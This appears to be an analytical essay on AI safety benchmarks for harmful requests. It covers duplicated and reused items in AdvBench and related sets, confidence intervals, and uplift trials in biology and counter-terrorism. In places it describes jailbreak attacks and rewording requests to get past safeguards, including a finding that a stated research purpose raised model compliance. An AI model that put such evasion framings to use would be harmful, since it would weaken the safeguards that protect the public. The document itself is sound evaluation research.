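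To check the difference, one of the researchers took 20 random items from each of three sets and spent ten minutes searching for answers on Google. They found answers for 50% of the AdvBench items, 55% of the MaliciousInstruct items (another older set), and none of HarmBench's contextual items.

With 20 items, a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure from about 27% to 73%, and a result of zero is compatible with a true figure as high as 14%. The searcher had also helped design the benchmark. Still, the gap is large enough that contextual items are very probably harder to search for. The test did not include HarmBench's standard items, which might well be about as searchable as the AdvBench items they imitate.

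A request can be hard to answer with a search engine and still offer little uplift. One of the sample contextual items concerns a misleading political message tailored to a particular voter, which no search engine would return but many people could write in a few minutes. The text accompanying a contextual item guarantees that the answer is new, but only sometimes that it is useful, as when a model has to compare several technical documents. Mazeika and colleagues also removed information from this text that could itself have helped an attacker, which may have made some of the items less realistic.

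They made several further passes to remove requests with common legitimate uses. For example, they left out a general question about a virology technique, because the students and researchers who would benefit from an answer plausibly far outnumber the people who would misuse it. It would be unfair to mark a model down for answering such a question. But some of the most useful information for a weapons maker is also useful to scientists, and this filter makes it harder to include requests for it.

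### How screening can remove high-uplift items

An example with invented numbers illustrates the combined effect of these screens. Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate requests, 100 of which would provide high uplift if a model answered them. Current models refuse 60% of the high-uplift requests and 90% of the others. The designer keeps only the refused requests and then applies the one-hour rule. Of the requests that remain, 5% of the high-uplift ones and 90% of the others pass.

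| Stage | High-uplift requests | Other requests | High-uplift share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Refused by current models | 60 | 810 | 6.9% |
| Also answerable within an hour | 3 | 729 | 0.4% |

A tenth of the candidates were high-uplift, but only about one in 244 of the final items is. The designer never intended to exclude them, and there is a good reason for each rule.

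The ratio of high-uplift requests to others shows how much each rule contributes. Each screen multiplies the ratio by the pass rate for high-uplift requests divided by the pass rate for the others:

$$\frac{100}{900}\times\frac{0.60}{0.90}\times\frac{0.05}{0.90}=\frac{1}{243}$$

The refusal rule reduces the ratio by a third. The one-hour rule divides it by 18, so the result depends mainly on the assumption that only 5% of high-uplift requests can pass that rule. If half of the high-uplift requests passed, 30 would remain and their final share would be about 4%.

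A low pass rate is largely what the meaning of uplift implies, since a model usually adds little except speed to what a layperson could write in an hour. The rate shouldn't be zero, though, because saving an hour may matter to someone who needs hundreds of answers, and some people wouldn't have known what to search for.

The assumption about refusals is less certain. HarmBench provides some support for it, because attacks succeeded considerably more often on contextual items than on others, even though contextual items could help an attacker more. But the accompanying text may simply have made those requests look more legitimate. Developers may also train their models especially hard to refuse requests about the most dangerous subjects. If models refused 95% of the high-uplift requests instead of 60%, about five would pass both screens and the final share would be 0.6%. The main conclusion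 therefore doesn't depend on models being worse at refusing high-uplift requests.

The starting share is also invented. A designer who began with 1% high-uplift requests would end with about 0.04%, and one who began with half would end with 3.6%. The example also assumes that, within each group, the requests that models refuse are as searchable as the rest.

Nobody can calculate from StrongREJECT's published counts how many high-uplift requests the one-hour rule kept out. About 70% of the benchmark's items were new, and people who know the rule will mostly write requests that satisfy it. The high-uplift requests they might otherwise have written never become candidates, so they aren't counted as rejections.

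### Copying from older datasets

Copying from older datasets has become common. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. Ten of the 2024 datasets took all of it. Language models wrote all of the content in 21 of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023.

More recent reviews don't give a directly comparable figure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks of all kinds, from conferences up to 2024. Of these, 43.3% included newly handwritten items, 42.6% reused other benchmarks, and 31.2% included items generated by a language model, with many using more than one source. The figures show that reuse is normal in the wider field, but they don't show how common it is in safety, because most of the benchmarks test abilities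 such as reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed use fixed, predefined data, which makes them easy to copy, but they didn't count how many were copied.

Röttger and colleagues see the increase as a sign that the field is maturing. This view has some merit, because reuse saves work and lets researchers compare results and correct earlier mistakes, as StrongREJECT did by screening old items. Bean and colleagues are more cautious. They recommend new data where possible, since reuse limits a designer's control over what the benchmark measures and increases the risk that test items have already appeared in a model's training data (contamination).

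Several later benchmarks drew on AdvBench. StrongREJECT took 25 items from it, and HarmBench's designers used it as a model for their standard items. Of the 100 items in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 came from AdvBench, 27 came from HarmBench or the TDC competition whose requests HarmBench had incorporated, and 55 were new. So 45% of JailbreakBench's items were reused, some of them from a benchmark that had itself imitated AdvBench.

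The attacks tested in *JailbreakBench* had fairly similar success rates on its copied and new items. The rates were often somewhat lower on the new items, probably because the sources had different mixes of subjects. The overall similarity suggests that the copied items did not greatly distort the results. It could also mean that the new items follow much the same pattern as the copied ones, in which case they add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated items would.

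Researchers continue to pool these sets. *Palette* (2026) combines HarmBench, StrongREJECT, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and another dataset, BeaverTails, with some original requests. The same AdvBench item could enter such a pool up to three times, directly and through StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, unless someone removed the duplicates. For its experiments, *Palette* uses 590 requests that Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, refused. That is reasonable because the study is about relaxing a model's refusals for authorized users, so it needs requests that the model refuses. But a 2023 model's refusals therefore helped determine the content of a 2026 test.

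Pooling can also make data reserved for testing less unfamiliar than it seems. *Chain of Risk* (2026) builds its main pool of about 43,000 requests from seven sources, including HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and reserves AdvBench and three other sets to test whether its findings transfer to "unseen prompt families." Although the two groups share no named source, StrongREJECT contains 25 AdvBench items and JailbreakBench contains 18, so up to 43 of AdvBench's 520 items (about 8%) could appear in both groups unless the researchers removed duplicates across them. An overlap that small wouldn't overturn a strong result, but because HarmBench imitates AdvBench, even AdvBench items with no exact match in the main pool may not be very unfamiliar.

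Counting exact copies can understate how much a benchmark draws on earlier ones. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) began *SORRY-Bench* with ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. They created 44 categories by merging and subdividing the existing ones and adding new ones where old requests did not fit. When they used GPT-4 to sort the old requests into these categories, they found large imbalances, with self-harm receiving about a third as many requests as fraud. After removing duplicates and poor items, they had too few requests for many categories, so they wrote more until each had ten. Only 26 of the final 440 items (5.9%) are identical to older ones. But Xie and colleagues also rewrote requests into a uniform style, and an exact-match count misses reworded requests and reused categories.

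Good scores on AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench are better evidence than a good score on just one of them, but they aren't three independent confirmations. The three benchmarks share some test requests, and they share even more of their assumptions about what a harmful request looks like.

People also keep using old datasets after the conditions in which the designers validated them have changed. Li and colleagues point out that software libraries have version numbers and warnings about outdated releases, but benchmarks have no equivalent system. Their interviewees often didn't know who was using their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether other developers had adopted it.

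The interviewees who worked in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five people recruited partly through the researchers' networks can't represent the industry, and their benchmarks covered subjects such as bias and mental health, not weapons. But if their experience is typical, the companies with the best records of what users ask use those records for private tests, while public benchmarks keep reusing requests that researchers and language models made up.

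## Stock examples and repetition in the test sets

A request for bomb-making instructions is a stock example, one that recurs across tests because everyone recognizes it as harmful. One or two such requests are reasonable in a benchmark, but Souly and colleagues counted 24 among AdvBench's 520 items. A model that complied with all 24 and refused everything else would have an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 0.2% for a model that failed only on a harm with a single item.

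Souly and colleagues found other defects. One AdvBench item wrongly treats ecological terrorism as terrorism against the environment. An item in another set asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which should not be in any model's training data, so the judge would probably be grading a made-up answer. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) add in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that AdvBench includes drug questions about things that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. A developer could reasonably let its model answer these, but the benchmark would count the answers as failures. These examples don't show what share of the items is defective.

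The repetition of familiar subjects goes beyond AdvBench. The ten older datasets that Xie and colleagues sorted had too many requests about fraud, breaking into computer systems, sexual content and social stereotypes, and too few about self-harm, crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy. Xie and colleagues think the datasets favor harms that people perceive as more prevalent. They judge the neglected harms to be equally important, but did not measure this. Fraud may well be more common than cruelty to animals, in which case some of the imbalance is justified.

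### How similar the items are

Counting the requests about one subject misses near-copies on all the others. For a more systematic audit, Golchin and Wetter, in *Intent Laundering*, used a small language model to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. They then compared every pair of items in a dataset by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

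Here $u$ and $v$ are the two embeddings, and identical texts have a similarity of 1. An item counts as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other item reaches a chosen threshold, and as unique otherwise. Nobody has established the right threshold, so Golchin and Wetter tried values from 0.7 to 0.99. For comparison, they ran the same check on random samples of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, matched in size to each safety dataset.

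At a similarity threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's items were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. Over 45% of AdvBench's items had a near-identical match at 0.95, and over 11% had one at 0.99, which is practically a copy. HarmBench's 200 standard items were much less repetitive, with 16% duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of an equally large sample of mathematics problems. When Golchin and Wetter merged duplicates at 0.9, all 200 HarmBench items remained, but AdvBench fell from 520 items to 207.

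Comparing AdvBench with mathematics problems can make it look more repetitive than it is. Two mathematics problems can require the same arithmetic but get a low similarity score because one is about apples and the other about trains. AdvBench's items are short commands that often begin the same way, so some of their similarity comes from form rather than content. Golchin and Wetter chose their embedding model partly to limit this effect, but ordinary chatbot requests of similar length would have been a better comparison.

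HarmBench allows a rough version of that comparison, since its standard items are also short commands about harmful subjects. It has fewer items, so each one has fewer chances to match another. But set size seems to matter little, because the duplication rate in the mathematics samples was only about 6% with 520 problems and 3.5% with 200. Most of AdvBench's repetition is therefore probably real. A likely cause is that a model expanded 50 handwritten requests into the full set, as *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) describes.

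The share of duplicated items is larger than the share that is redundant, because one item from each group of duplicates is still useful. If 45% of 520 items had a near-identical partner and the duplicates all came in pairs, 234 items would form 117 pairs. Removing one item from each pair would leave 403 distinct items, a loss of 22%. The loss would be greater if the groups were larger. The 207 items left after merging at 0.9 are therefore a better guide to how much AdvBench tests than any of the percentages.

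### Openly incriminating wording

Golchin and Wetter also looked at the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench's standard items combined. Many were "triggering cues", their term for expressions with overtly negative or sensitive connotations. Some, such as "steal", have these connotations in any context, while others acquire them from the rest of the request, as when the user adds a wish to avoid getting caught. The counts mostly reflect AdvBench, which supplied 72% of the items.

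According to Golchin and Wetter, even minimally capable offenders rarely use such incriminating language, because it easily sets off a model's safeguards. If they are right, these benchmarks test models on requests that hardly anyone with bad intentions would send. Their experiments with reworded items are good evidence that models react to the language, but they don't show how offenders write. Golchin and Wetter base that claim on earlier research about attacks, and they did not compare the items with a sample of real malicious requests.

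Research on attacks mostly concerns people who are trying to defeat a safeguard, and they have a reason to disguise what they want. Other people may ask directly. Prosecutors regularly present search histories in which a suspect typed the incriminating question outright, and people may be just as careless with a chatbot. Someone running a downloaded model at home may not expect anyone to be watching, and so may not disguise a request.

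Some of the cues are also weak evidence of artificial wording. Golchin and Wetter include a phrase about committing suicide, but a person in despair is not an adversary and may not want to hide anything. They also include "tutorial" and "step-by-step instructions", which people often use in innocent questions.

The audit makes a good case that AdvBench's wording doesn't represent skilled attackers, but it doesn't establish that the wording is unrealistic for everyone who might do harm. Even a determined offender might ask plainly first and rephrase only after a refusal. If offenders do avoid open wording, it's partly because models refuse it, and they would no longer need to disguise their requests if a model stopped refusing plain ones.

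### How duplicates make a score look more certain

A score based on 520 items looks more precise than one based on 207. But if a model always treats near-duplicates alike, its answer to one item in a group already reveals its answers to the rest. For $n$ items in groups of sizes $m_1, m_2, \ldots$, the effective number of independent items is then

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_c m_c^2}$$

If AdvBench's 207 groups were all the same size, the effective number would be 207. Uneven groups make it smaller. A single group containing all 24 bomb requests would lower it to about 153, even if the other groups were equal in size, because that one subject would have so much influence on the average.

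The table shows the consequences for a model with a 5% attack success rate. The range is the usual 95% confidence interval, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$.

| Assumption about AdvBench's 520 items | Effective number of items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 520 | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| 207 equal groups, answered alike within each group | 207 | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| The same, but with one group of 24 | 153 | 1.5% to 8.5% |

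Repetition also makes a perfect score weaker evidence of safety. A model that refused 520 independent items could still have a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. With 207 independent items, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

Real models don't treat near-duplicates exactly alike, so the true interval probably lies between the first row and the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for estimating the uncertainty from the answers themselves. For a large test, the corrected standard error is practically equal to

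$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{D_1^2+D_2^2+\cdots+D_k^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups. $D_1$ is the first group's total score minus the number of items in the group times the test's average score, and the other $D$ terms are defined the same way. When scores within a group rise and fall together, their deviations add up and the error grows. When they are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error, which treats every item as independent. Miller tried the formula on tests of general ability. On one reading test, with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On another test it was 1.10 times the ordinary one, so the size of the correction has to be calculated from the data.

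All these calculations treat the items as a random sample from a larger population of requests. For AdvBench, that population is at best the requests a model might write from the same 50 starting ideas, so even a correct interval gives no information about how the tested model would handle different harms.

Duplicates can also change the score itself. In *FUSE*, a test of chemical and biological misuse, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked their 200 harmful queries for overlapping wording and concluded that they amounted to 162 distinct ones. All the near-duplicates came from one older dataset of questions about laboratory protocols. Jin and colleagues calculated that treating all 200 queries as independent would make an interval too narrow by a factor of 1.11, a modest error. Their check looked for shared sequences of characters, so it could have missed queries with the same meaning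 but different wording.

Jin and colleagues also gave each group of duplicates the weight of one query. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of queries without a compliant answer then rose from 23.0% (46 of 200) to 28.4% (46 of 162), as would be expected if the model had complied with every repeated query. The duplicates had made it look less safe. On AdvBench, duplicates could easily have the opposite effect, since a model that reliably refuses bomb requests gets credit for it 24 times. Jin and colleagues' reweighting hardly changed the ranking of the 12 models they tested, so duplicates can distort a model's percentage with little effect on its rank.

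Beyer and colleagues say that few papers report any uncertainty. The commonly used datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers test just 40 or 50 of them. With 75 successful attacks in 150 attempts, the true rate could be between about 42% and 58%, even if every item is independent. Repetition makes small samples even less reliable. A random sample of 50 AdvBench requests would include two or three about bombs on average, and could include several more.

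### Why stock examples persist

The most obvious practical advantage of stock examples is that people quickly agree they are harmful. A researcher who includes a bomb request doesn't need to argue that a model should refuse it. Beyer and colleagues recommend that jailbreak tests include only content that most or all developers consider harmful, since otherwise a model loses points for answering something its developer chose to allow. This is a fair rule for comparing defenses, but it favors the most familiar harms over new or disputed ones.

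Familiar requests also seem easy to judge, because almost anyone can tell whether a reply looks like instructions for a bomb, but it is harder to tell whether the instructions would work. Souly and colleagues describe a published jailbreak with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4, which its developers illustrated with the opening of a reply to a bomb request. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack and read the full replies, they found no useful information about explosives. An answer without useful content could pass as harmful because the subject was so obviously dangerous.

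Researchers keep using old test items, even ones they know are flawed, so that they can compare results. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different sets of malicious-code requests are not directly comparable, because the sets differ in the requests they contain and in how the answers are labeled. Researchers who want to compare a new defense with an older one therefore have to reuse the old items or rerun the old defense on new ones. Beyer and colleagues note that even leading AI companies with large private test sets use public ones to make their results comparable with academic work.

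Rerunning everything can take a lot of computation. One well-known automated attack, at its default settings, runs the model 256,000 times for a single item. A small, familiar set keeps these experiments feasible for a university group. Fifty items are enough to show that an attack works if it succeeds on nearly all of them, but too few to show that one defense is two percentage points better than another.

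Publication is also simpler with stock examples, because many of them, like StrongREJECT's items, ask for things that are already easy to find online.

When people reuse datasets, the familiar examples become even more familiar. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse datasets for provoking harmful answers. The researchers searched for interviewees on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, but stopped after 100 results because many of the later ones duplicated datasets higher up the list. Ten interviewees reused existing datasets without revising them, but this doesn't show how common reuse is, because the researchers deliberately recruited both creators and reusers. They point out that people who reuse a dataset also work within its original assumptions about what counts as harm. Several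 interviewees worried about redundancy, since many requests may differ by only a few words.

### Stock examples as a minimum check

The best reason to keep stock examples is that some models still fail on them. Golchin and Wetter sent the 207 distinct AdvBench items, in their original wording, to ten models. Eight had attack success rates below 5%, and two of those never failed. But a version of Grok 4 gave harmful answers to 17.87% of the items (37 of them), and Llama 3.3 70B to 10.14%. An old, repetitive test thus exposed a weakness that a buyer would want to know about. Rerunning the same items can also show whether a model has become less safe after an update or after a customer retrains it for a special purpose.

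A failure on these items is more informative than a pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of well-protected models and 80% of poorly protected ones pass. A failure would then multiply the odds that a model is poorly protected by four, while a pass would multiply the odds that it is well protected by only about 1.2.

Published results suggest that passing became common early. *S-Eval* (2024) compared five safety benchmarks and found that most models already scored 95% or more on AdvBench. Scores on AdvBench spanned 5.74 and 7.53 percentage points in the two languages tested, compared with 19.53 and 22.36 on the most demanding of the other established sets. AdvBench would therefore give a buyer very little help in choosing among these models.

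A minimum check also needs harmless items, to catch over-refusal. *JailbreakBench* pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, partly to catch models that react only to keywords. A model that refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one has at least distinguished between them.

A minimum check needs only a few bomb requests, not 24, and the rest could be replaced with requests about subjects that AdvBench neglects. Even then, a pass would show only that the model refuses to help with well-known harms when a user asks openly. It would not show that the model refuses disguised versions of the same requests or withholds specialized information that a capable attacker can't easily find elsewhere.

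## How much a harmful answer would help an attacker

Uplift is the help that a model adds to what a person could already do. Researchers estimate it by comparing a model's answers with web search results, by testing models on questions that experts wrote, or by giving people a task and letting only some of them use a model.

### With and without the model

Suppose a person would complete some step of an attack with probability $p_1$ using the model and $p_0$ without it. The uplift is then

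$$U = p_1 - p_0$$

Many studies report the ratio $p_1/p_0$ instead. Either way, the result depends on who the person is and what they would use in place of the model. The table gives hypothetical probabilities of completing a difficult laboratory step. One of the alternatives is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| What the person uses | Novice | Trained biologist |
|---|---|---|
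| Nothing | 0.1% | 20% |
| A search engine | 2% | 40% |
| An older or open-weight model | 5% | 50% |
| The new model | 6% | 60% |

The new model multiplies the novice's chances of success by 60 compared with having no help, by three compared with a search engine, and by only 1.2 compared with the older model. It multiplies the biologist's chances by only 1.5 compared with a search engine, but that is a gain of 20 percentage points, while the novice gains four. Novices are therefore the greater concern if judged by ratio alone, but biologists are if judged by percentage points. Expected damage depends on the percentage-point gains and on how many people in each group would try.

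Anthropic usually compares its models with a search engine. When it announced Fable 5, it described uplift as help that people could not have received from other sources, such as internet search. Other tests compare a newer model with an older one. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, participants had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task was harmless, and the speed-up is relative to using the older model, not to working without AI. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar comparison for a virology exercise, in which participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and those using Opus 4.6 averaged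 6.6.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding what its model should refuse needs to know what an attacker could get elsewhere, including from open-weight models with their safeguards removed. A government that wants to know whether AI has made attacks easier needs to compare the present with a world without AI. The two baselines can give very different answers. If five companies release equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other four, even if the five together have made an attack much easier.

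### Comparing answers with a web search

The most direct way to apply this idea to a harmful-request benchmark is to collect a model's answers and check how much they add to what a competent searcher would find. Tech Against Terrorism, which produced one of the specialist taxonomies described earlier, did this in the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It announced the results in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* on July 1, 2026, and its director, Adam Hadley, described them at greater length in *CTC Sentinel* (2026), a journal published at West Point.

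The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed (available only through a service). Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses. Its taxonomy lists 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism (151 in the press release), and the pilot tested 26 of them. Each test was a single question in English, with no follow-up or attempt to get around a refusal. Some questions stated a wish to cause harm, some gave no purpose, and others gave a benign one such as research.

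For comparison, an automated agent ran equivalent web searches and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Tech Against Terrorism then graded the difference between the model's answer and the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, Tech Against Terrorism also considered whether the model's answer was accurate, since a confident but wrong answer would not help an attacker.

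The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave meaningful uplift. Since 43% were not full refusals, that leaves roughly one response in ten that didn't fully refuse but added little to a web search. A benchmark that counted everything except a full refusal as harmful would have overstated the number of useful answers by about 30%.

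Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. Hadley concludes in CTC Sentinel that developers seem to have built safeguards around the questions they expected. That fits the pattern, although the low refusal rate on edged weapons may be defensible, because a model can add little to what people already know about knives, while the low rate on chemical weapons is much harder to defend.

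Changing the stated purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, with the technical content of the request unchanged. The answer would help an attacker just as much under either purpose, and an attacker can easily lie about the purpose. A benchmark that includes only requests with an openly harmful purpose would therefore miss many of the answers that would help an attacker.

Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond publicly available information at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive subjects, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on. These counts may sound worse than they are, because more attempts make it more likely that a model will do this at least once. A model with a 4% chance of exceeding the search results on each of 20 such requests would have a 56% chance of doing so at least once, which is about the share of models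 that did. One accurate answer about a weapon can still matter, but the counts don't show how often an attacker would get one.

Third parties had removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model supplied the same number of responses, leaving these two out would raise the full-refusal rate from 57% to about 61% and lower the share of responses with meaningful uplift from a third to no less than 28%. The main finding would still hold, but the adjusted figures better describe how ordinary models behave.

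The figures for individual subjects are less certain. Testing 26 kinds of misuse on 27 models with three stated purposes takes 2,106 responses, so the pilot could include little more than one basic request per kind of misuse. Giving 27 models the same request shows how the models differ, but not how they would handle other requests on the same subject. The uplift grades also depend on how well the agent searched. A poor search would make every model look more helpful, and a better search than most people could do would make every model look less helpful.

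Tech Against Terrorism also has an interest in the result. It wants developers to use its taxonomy in their own tests, and Hadley argues in the same article that too much AI safety funding goes to speculative catastrophes. The German broadcaster DW, which reported on the pilot, describes the organization as a watchdog supported by the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but they come from one self-funded pilot, and another group should repeat it.

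Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because a real user could rephrase a request after a refusal. This reasoning is convincing for compliance but less so for uplift, because nobody tried to carry out a task with the answers. An answer can look better than a web search without making success more likely.

Anthropic uses a similar comparison but relies on experts who work with the model at length. In its September 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, the model underlying Fable 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios and rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. On this scale, 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median was 2. Two of the chemistry experts considered the model comparable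 to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it 0. When experts disagree this widely, a panel of a few people can't settle how much a model helps.

### Questions written by experts

Expert-written questions are cheaper because a developer can rerun them on every new model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical virology problems and includes images. Experts averaged 22.1% on it, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 58%.

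This comparison is better evidence of uplift than an ordinary exam score. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. If specialists with internet access usually fail to find the answer in that time, a layperson with a search engine probably won't find it either. The answers to questions like these are therefore much harder to find than the answers to StrongREJECT's items, which a layperson had to be able to answer within an hour.

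A test score measures how well the model answers questions, but an attacker also has to ask the right question and recognize a wrong answer. Experts write these tests in technical language that a novice might not know. The questions also include all the necessary details, whereas someone whose experiment has failed may not know which of 20 details to mention.

Some automated tests can also give high scores to answers that would not work. Anthropic plans to stop reporting a DNA design test because it increasingly doubts that the results indicate whether the designs would be biologically viable. The test's grading can reject approaches that might work and accept some that would not.

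### Trials with people

A randomized trial avoids much of this guesswork by assigning people at random to work with or without a model and comparing what they achieve. Trials in biology test people on harmless substitutes for dangerous work, or on questions about it, so researchers still have to assume how well the results carry over to a real attack.

In a pilot reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology lab had three days to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. In the largest laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that resemble the steps of making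 a virus from its genetic sequence. In a computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices answered biology questions and completed longer design and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

| Trial | Outcome | With a model | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Finished on first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Too few people for a useful estimate |
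| Hong and colleagues | Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy across eight benchmarks | about 17% | about 5% | Odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

The Los Alamos result could be due to chance. If the model made no difference, the group using it would still do at least this much better about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so that everyone could try as much of the procedure as possible. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented the study as a test of the method, and its most useful lesson is that a trial has little room to detect uplift if most of the control group can finish the task without a model.

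Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because hardly anyone in either group finished. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong track records, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their forecasts were 12% without a model and 27% with one, so they also expected the model to more than double the success rate. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It would therefore usually have missed a true increase from 6.6% to about 12%.

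Results on the individual tasks were somewhat more favorable to the models. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a pooled analysis of the tasks that they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

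Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect. In their summary, they describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, which is closer to 3.4 times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without them, while experts scored 22.2%. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Some of them may have run into a refusal without mentioning it, but the figure suggests that refusals seldom stopped anyone.

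Participants in both trials had access to largely the same generation of models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The models' knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain why one trial found large uplift and the other found little or none. The trials differed most in the work they required, since Zhang's participants were finished once they had a correct answer, while Hong's still had most of their work to do.

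*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a larger trial across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, in which 527 teams played attackers and 67 specialists assessed the results without knowing which teams had used a model. Overall uplift was below the chosen threshold, though not necessarily zero. Uplift was slightly above the threshold for radiological threats, and biology was the least concerning. These results fit poorly with the common view that models help most with biology, and they are a reason not to generalize from biology trials to every kind of weapon.

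### Why the novices struggled in the laboratory

One explanation for the laboratory result is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing something and can't easily learn from text. Both groups in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which supports this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better models may make little difference until they can teach manual skills.

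Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the chat transcripts and lab notebooks with the research institute RAND and reached a different conclusion in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They focused on a task in which participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis had recorded 56 of the 77 participants with access to models as choosing correctly. But many had requested several materials, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

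The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). Wrong advice from the models often caused the bad choices, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well despite poor advice may also have been better in the laboratory. It also doesn't show how much uplift a 2026 model would provide, which would require a new control group to measure. Still, it makes the 2025 result a poor basis for reassurance about current models.

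Jia, Bostock and Mak, who also work at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* and argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational lab skills. The cell culture results give this some support, since more than half of the novices without a model managed a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, and the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

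Skill also affects how much a person can get from a model. In its June 2026 tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven chemists with PhDs access to the model and three others only the internet. It found that the model contributed more when the user had more scientific expertise, although less specialized users also benefited. The later tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest a reason. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, including doses and yields that turned out to be guesses, while others carried them forward.

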